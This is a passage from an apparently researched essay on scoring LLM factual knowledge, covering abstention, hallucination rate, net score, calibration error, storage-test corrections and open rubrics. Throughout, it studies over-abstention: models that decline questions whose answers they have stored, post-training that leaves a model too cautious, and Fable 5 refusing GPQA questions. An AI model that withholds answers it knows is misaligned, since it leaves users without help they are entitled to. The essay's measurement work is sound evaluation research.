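Kusuma and colleagues object that the sampling method of Cheng and colleagues treats inconsistency as ignorance. They report that 94.7% of the questions the method labels unanswerable are answerable from the corpus. But 94.7% of the whole test set is answerable (10,672 of 11,266), so labeling questions unanswerable at random would be expected to give the same figure.

One possible explanation is that Pythia failed the strict test on almost every question, so the "unknown" group was nearly the whole test set. This is plausible because the prompted model got only 31% of the answerable questions right in a single attempt, and the strict test requires ten right answers out of ten. But Pythia would have to fail very consistently, because if only answerable questions passed, about 160 passes would be enough to pull the figure below 94.7%.

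Alternatively, answerable and unanswerable questions may have passed equally often, perhaps because some of the 594 have the wrong label or are easy to guess. Or the researchers may have calculated the figure on other questions, and the match is a coincidence, though not a very surprising one, since 95.3% of their training questions are answerable.

If the first explanation is right, the objection holds for Pythia, because a test that almost no question can pass doesn't separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The objection wouldn't apply to the model that Cheng and colleagues used, which passed on 45% of its TriviaQA questions. Comparing the pass rates on answerable and unanswerable questions would be more informative. If sampling tracked exposure at all, the rate should be clearly higher for answerable questions.

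### Where the labels disagree

The dispute doesn't depend on that number. The table shows how each method would judge an abstention in five situations, assuming the corpus search makes no mistakes and no right answer is a lucky guess.

| Situation | Corpus search | All ten samples right | At least one right | Storage standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus states the fact, and the model always recalls it | fault | fault | fault | fault |
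| The corpus states it, and the model is right in 3 samples of 10 | fault | correct | fault | fault |
| The corpus states it, and the model recalls it only in its original context | fault | correct | correct | fault |
| The corpus states it once, and the model did not store it | fault | correct | correct | correct |
| The corpus never states it, but the model always infers it | correct | fault | fault | fault |

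Kusuma and colleagues have the better argument about the second and third rows, where the model learned the fact but has trouble recalling it. A developer who sees only "unknown" can't tell whether to add documents or work on recall. Training the model to abstain on those questions, as Cheng and colleagues did, teaches it to withhold facts it has learned.

Yang and colleagues have the better argument about the fourth row. Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure hardly changes a small model, so it seems harsh to call the model dishonest when it abstains on a fact it saw once in training. Users also care little about what the corpus contained. If the model would be wrong seven times out of ten, "I don't know" may well be more helpful than an answer, even though the weights hold the fact.

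None of the three methods in the table matches the storage standard in every row. A benchmark could match it more closely by adding WikiProfile's context prompts to the sampled questions and counting a fact as known if any fair prompt produces it more often than guessing would. For a fully open model, researchers could combine these labels with a corpus search to sort questions into four groups: never stated, stated but not stored, stored but not recalled, and recalled. For a closed model, they can distinguish the last two groups from each other, but not the first two.

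## What abstention and calibration scores can claim without the corpus

Most published evaluations of factual knowledge score a model by counting its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, without trying to label what it knew. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the count, so the scores don't require the training corpus. Problems arise when a report uses the scores to explain why the model abstained.

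### Scores built from the same counts

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30. The table gives the usual scores, where *c*, *p* and *i* are the numbers of correct, partly correct and incorrect answers, *a* is the number of abstentions, and *N* is the total number of questions.

| Score | Formula | This model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 50% |
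| Share attempted | (*c* + *p* + *i*) / *N* | 70% |
| Accuracy when attempting | *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i*) | 71% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempting | 59% |
| Hallucination rate | *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) | 40% |
| Net score | 100 (*c* − *i*) / *N* | 30 |
| Score with a three-point penalty | 100 (*c* − 3*i*) / *N* | −10 |

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. Only 20% of this model's replies are wrong, but its hallucination rate is 40%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, its correct and wrong answers would add up to 142%. Under the formula in the table, Gemini was wrong on about 40% of the questions.

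The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduces OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 short factual questions to 1,000, with fewer errors and repeats. The table shows four of the models the paper tested without search tools. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Attempted | Accuracy when attempting | F1 | Hallucination rate | Net score |
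|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.9% | 55.6 | 98% | 12 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 96.5% | 23.8% | 23.4 | 95% | −51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% | 28.3 | 20% | 3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 40.4% | 42.8% | 24.6 | 28% | −6 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 Mini, but it ranks last of the three by F1 or net score because it answered nearly every question and got about 74% of all questions wrong. These models are old, but the arithmetic would be the same for new ones.

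All these scores depend on what the grader counts as an abstention. In SimpleQA Verified, a reply that offers several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted, while a hedged reply that settles on a wrong answer counts as incorrect. Haas and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions partly because the earlier grader often graded such replies inconsistently.

### Current results on AA-Omniscience

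The net score is the main result of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to write its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. The model has no search tools.

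A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Models have improved a lot since then. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) with 54, even though that version dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which with its net score implies about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or only partly correct. Fable therefore gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right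 answer does good.

A low hallucination rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get such a rate by declining almost every question it can't answer, however little it knows.

### Calibration error

None of the scores so far uses a model's stated confidence, although Jackson and colleagues describe their benchmark as measuring "knowledge calibration". To measure calibration directly, an evaluator asks for a confidence with each answer and sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

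$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose the model in the example gave 40 of its 70 answers with 90% confidence and got 32 of them right, which is 80%. It gave the other 30 with 60% confidence and got 18 right, which is 60%. Confidence and accuracy differ only in the first bin, so the error is 40/70 × 0.10, or about 0.06.

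A model can have a small calibration error even when its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. If the model had claimed 71% confidence in all 70 answers, its error would have been almost zero, since it got 71% of them right, but the confidence wouldn't have shown which answers to doubt. An evaluation should therefore also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, for example as an AUC. In the two-bin example, the AUC is 0.62, not much better than guessing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that self-reported confidence doesn't reliably separate the two across model families. For one DeepSeek configuration, the average confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

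Calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Moon asked models whether their own answers were correct and used labelled questions to convert the responses into probabilities. When the labels came from the questions used in the evaluation, answering only above a 50% threshold worked better than letting the model decide whether to answer. With labels from TriviaQA and a 75% threshold, the method did worse than the model's own decisions on PopQA, another set of trivia questions. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete without the set of questions it applies to.

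The calculation also covers only the 70 questions the model answered. To include the 30 abstentions, an evaluator has to ask the model for a best guess and a confidence level on those too.

### What the scores leave open

Two models could both have produced the 50 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 30 abstentions, even if one has stored all 30 of the facts it declined to give, perhaps because post-training made it too cautious, and the other has stored none of them. Both models would have the same scores in the first table, and the same calibration error on their answers if their confidences match. The scores alone therefore can't determine whether over-abstention is zero, 30 questions or anything in between.

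The same doubt applies to the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1. Carbon may have stored as many of the facts as Fable but abstained on some of them, or it may have stored fewer. A developer needs to know which is true to decide whether to change the training data or the post-training, though a customer choosing between the models may not care.

The wrong answers are just as ambiguous. Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers wrongly "when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing the answer". That assumes the model lacks every fact it gets wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models had put substantial probability on the correct answer in 16% to 47% of their wrong answers, depending on the model, and that this share rose with model size. For some of those questions, the better reply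 might have been the correct answer rather than a refusal.

What a report can claim therefore depends on what else the evaluator measured:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| When the model says 80%, it is right about 80% of the time | stated confidences and graded answers |
| It declines instead of guessing wrongly | the same questions with abstaining forbidden |
| It abstains when it is unsure | its confidence on the same questions, measured separately |
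| It abstains because it never learned the fact | storage tests |
| It knows the limits of its training | storage tests, and a search of the corpus or facts it cannot have seen |

The first three rows need no corpus. To test the second, the evaluator tells the model to guess on the 30 questions it declined. If 25 guesses are wrong, abstaining prevented 25 errors. The five correct guesses suggest over-abstention, though some may be luck. The true number of over-abstentions could also be higher than five, because a model can fail an ordinary question about a fact that it gives in another context.

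The GPT-4o experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which confidence predicted abstention, is an example of the third row. They also added features of the question's text to the prediction to check whether the model was simply reacting to certain topics or types of question. This kind of evidence can show that low confidence leads to abstention, but not why confidence is low, since a model may be unsure either because it has never seen a fact or because it struggles to recall it.

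Developers often limit their claims to those in the table's first rows. Kalai and colleagues take the name "net score" from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's test results. They also cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, as ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Both the score and the ranking concern the model's replies. A good net score does not prove that the model recognises gaps in its training, which is the claim in the last row.

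Benchmark makers can choose questions whose answers models are more likely to have seen in training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires Wikipedia to support every answer in one of its tests, so models were probably exposed to those facts. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions whose sources belonged to publishers that restrict AI crawlers. This makes an abstention on one of the remaining questions more likely to be a fault by the exposure standard. Neither choice shows whether a model stored the fact.

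### Correcting an imperfect storage test

An evaluator can narrow the range of possible over-abstention by testing whether the model has stored the answers to the questions it declined. If the evaluator knows the tests' error rates, a standard formula can correct the total for them.

The *sensitivity* of a test is the share of stored facts that it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of facts the model hasn't stored that it correctly reports as absent. If π is the true share of stored facts, positive results come from the stored facts that the test detects and from its false positives on the rest:

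$$\text{positive share}=\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

$$\hat\pi=\frac{\text{positive share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Suppose a model abstains on 400 questions and 30% of them, or 120, test positive. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimate is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75, or 33%, which is about 133 questions. The test would detect 107 of those and wrongly flag 13 of the other 267, for a total of 120 positives.

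If the specificity is only 0.85, the estimate falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or 23%. With the same test results, about 40 fewer abstentions now count as over-abstention.

The estimate's margin of error comes from the sample of 400 questions and from the measurements of sensitivity and specificity. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), which applies the formula to antibody tests, splits the variance into these three parts. If the evaluator measured sensitivity on 100 facts known to be stored and specificity on 100 known not to be, the 95% interval around the 33% estimate runs from about 25% to 41%. If the evaluator knew both rates exactly, it would run from about 27% to 39%. An evaluator can also get an interval by repeatedly resampling the data and the error rates, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does.

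The correction becomes unreliable when the test is weak. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how much better the test is than guessing. A one-point error in the share of positives moves the estimate by 1.3 points when the denominator is 0.75 and by 10 points when it is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply when the denominator is small.

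*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that reported no defects in one set of conversations, and argues that such a result can't limit the true defect rate without independent human labels. Similarly, a storage test that finds nothing can't limit how many facts the model has stored if the test's sensitivity is unknown. But if the evaluator had good evidence that the test detects at least a fifth of stored facts, no positives among 400 abstentions would imply that the model had stored at most about 4% of the facts it abstained on.

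The formula estimates how many questions concern stored facts but doesn't identify which ones do. With a specificity of 0.95, a question that tests positive has an 89% chance of concerning a stored fact, and one that tests negative still has a 10% chance.

### Error rates from another model

The evaluator can measure specificity on the model under test by using facts published after its release, if they are about as easy to guess as the benchmark's facts. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires facts that the model has stored but declines to give, and nobody can list those for a closed model. One option is to teach invented facts to an open-weight model, train it to abstain more often, and count how many of those facts the tests still recover.

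Using that number for another model assumes that the test errs equally often on both. Similarly, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states that evaluators can reuse an automatic judge's error rates only if the judge behaves the same way on every model's output. The assumption is harder to defend for storage tests, because the model being tested produces the test result.

A stronger model is better at guessing a name from context, which lowers specificity. An evaluator who reuses the specificity measured on a small model could then estimate that the stronger model had stored 33% of the facts when it had stored 23%. A more cautious model may decline the test prompts too, which lowers sensitivity. If sensitivity were 0.5 instead of 0.8, with specificity at 0.95, the same 30% positive rate would mean that the model had stored 56% of the facts.

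A model probably abstains on the stored facts that are hardest to elicit. A test's sensitivity measured on all the model's stored facts would then be too high for the ones it abstains on, and the estimate of over-abstention would be too low. An honest report would give the estimate for several plausible pairs of error rates.

### A bound that depends on the corpus

Theory might also help us infer something about training data from scores. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which has only been pretrained, should make errors even if its corpus contains none. They argue that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

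Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the corpus and half are false ones picked at random. The model labels a statement "valid" if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements and |*V*| is the number of valid ones. Then:

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{share mislabelled}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The term δ is the difference between how often the training text and the model's own output land above that threshold. Pretraining should keep it small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities.

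If a model has never seen a person's birthday, and we ignore leap years and abstentions, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364 for labeling a date valid, so the model labels every date invalid and is wrong on the half of the test where the date is correct. The lower bound on its error rate is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, which matches how often a model that picks dates at random is wrong.

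To apply this to a whole corpus, Kalai and colleagues need to know how many questions concern facts that it never stated. They use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten mentions are of facts that appear only once, so the chance that the next mention concerns someone new is about 20%. If *s* is this share and *N* the number of training examples, then for facts with no pattern to learn, with a probability of at least 99%:

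$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here |*E*| is the number of possible wrong answers to the question with the fewest. For birthdays, with *s* at 20%, a billion examples and δ near zero, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples, the third term is much larger and the bound drops to about 8%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of the bound that left out questions and abstentions.

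An outsider can't apply the result to a closed model because *s* has to be counted in the training data. A count from a stand-in corpus can't replace it, because a birthday that appears once there may appear many times in the hidden corpus or not at all.

The bound also applies only while δ stays small. "Calibration" here means that the model's output matches its training text at one threshold, regardless of the confidence the model states when asked. Post-training can make δ large by teaching the model to abstain. So if a closed assistant gets 20% of birthdays wrong, we can't infer that 20% of the birthdays in its corpus appear once.

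Kalai and colleagues argue that the theorem makes hallucinations inevitable only for base models, although some people read it more broadly. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They also argue that some questions can't be answered by any model, so accuracy will never reach 100% and models will always need to abstain sometimes. This is their reply to people who expect hallucinations to disappear as accuracy rises.

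### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

Most popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, which rewards guessing. To change that, Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state how the evaluator will score answers, which they call an *open rubric*. For example, the prompt may say that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. This sets the same 75% confidence threshold for answering as a three-point penalty for errors.

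One simple way to reduce errors is to have a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. In a test of four models on SimpleQA, this lowered accuracy, the usual score, for all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected the method, even though it raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 28.

With open rubrics, the method helped under every penalty. When the stated penalty for errors was zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose slightly. When the stated penalty was equivalent to one point, GPT-5's net score rose from 18 to 30.

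One objection is that a model may ignore the stated penalty. In Moon's tests, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed how often the small open models abstained when an added line limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" (−0.8 percentage points). Without that line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, when it should have risen. A model with fixed beliefs should also never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one, but for one version, decisions on up to 40% of questions broke such rules.

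Moon then gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Moon reports that *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that abstention stayed nearly flat as the stated penalty rose.

These results count against the models but not the proposal, because an open rubric exposed the problem. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to compare its chance of being right with a threshold but doesn't ensure that it can estimate that chance.

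Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so an ordinary prompt is closer to real use. An evaluator can run prompts with and without a stated threshold, and a run with no penalty for wrong answers also provides forced guesses on the questions the model declined.

Leaderboards may already be changing. In its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and non-hallucination 5%. If non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, the model with 50 right, 20 wrong and 30 declined would gain from one more guess only if that guess were more than about 63% likely to be right. This creates an incentive to abstain, but the prompt doesn't state the threshold. The index also treats every abstention alike, whether or not the model had stored the answer.

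### What an evaluation report should state

Readers can check an evaluation's claims only if the report includes the following:

- **The model.** The report should give the exact version, its settings and any tools. It should also name any other model that answered in its place. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI in which Claude Opus 4.8 retried the questions that Fable 5 had refused. Counting those refusals as failures cut Fable's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a science test, from 93% to 56%.
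- **The prompt.** Readers need its full text, including any instruction to abstain and any stated penalty.
- **The counts.** With the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and declined questions, readers can calculate any of the scores. Policy refusals need a separate count.
- **The grader.** The report should explain how it treats hedged replies and how often it agrees with people. On a random sample of Moon's replies, a language model agreed with the human-checked labels 97% of the time and a simple text-matching program 84%.
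- **The questions.** Their sources, dates and selection all affect the scores. Haas and colleagues, for instance, favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, which puts those models at a disadvantage.
- **Confidence.** For a calibration claim, the report should say how the evaluator obtained the confidences, which questions they cover, and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.
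- **Forced guesses.** The share of declined questions that the model gets right when it must answer belongs next to the abstention rate.
- **Storage.** A claim that the model lacked the facts it declined needs the test prompts, the raw share of positives, the sensitivity and specificity, and the model on which the evaluator measured them.
- **Exposure.** A claim about what the model saw in training needs the name of the corpus that someone searched and the method of the search. If nobody outside the developer has searched the real one, the report should say so.
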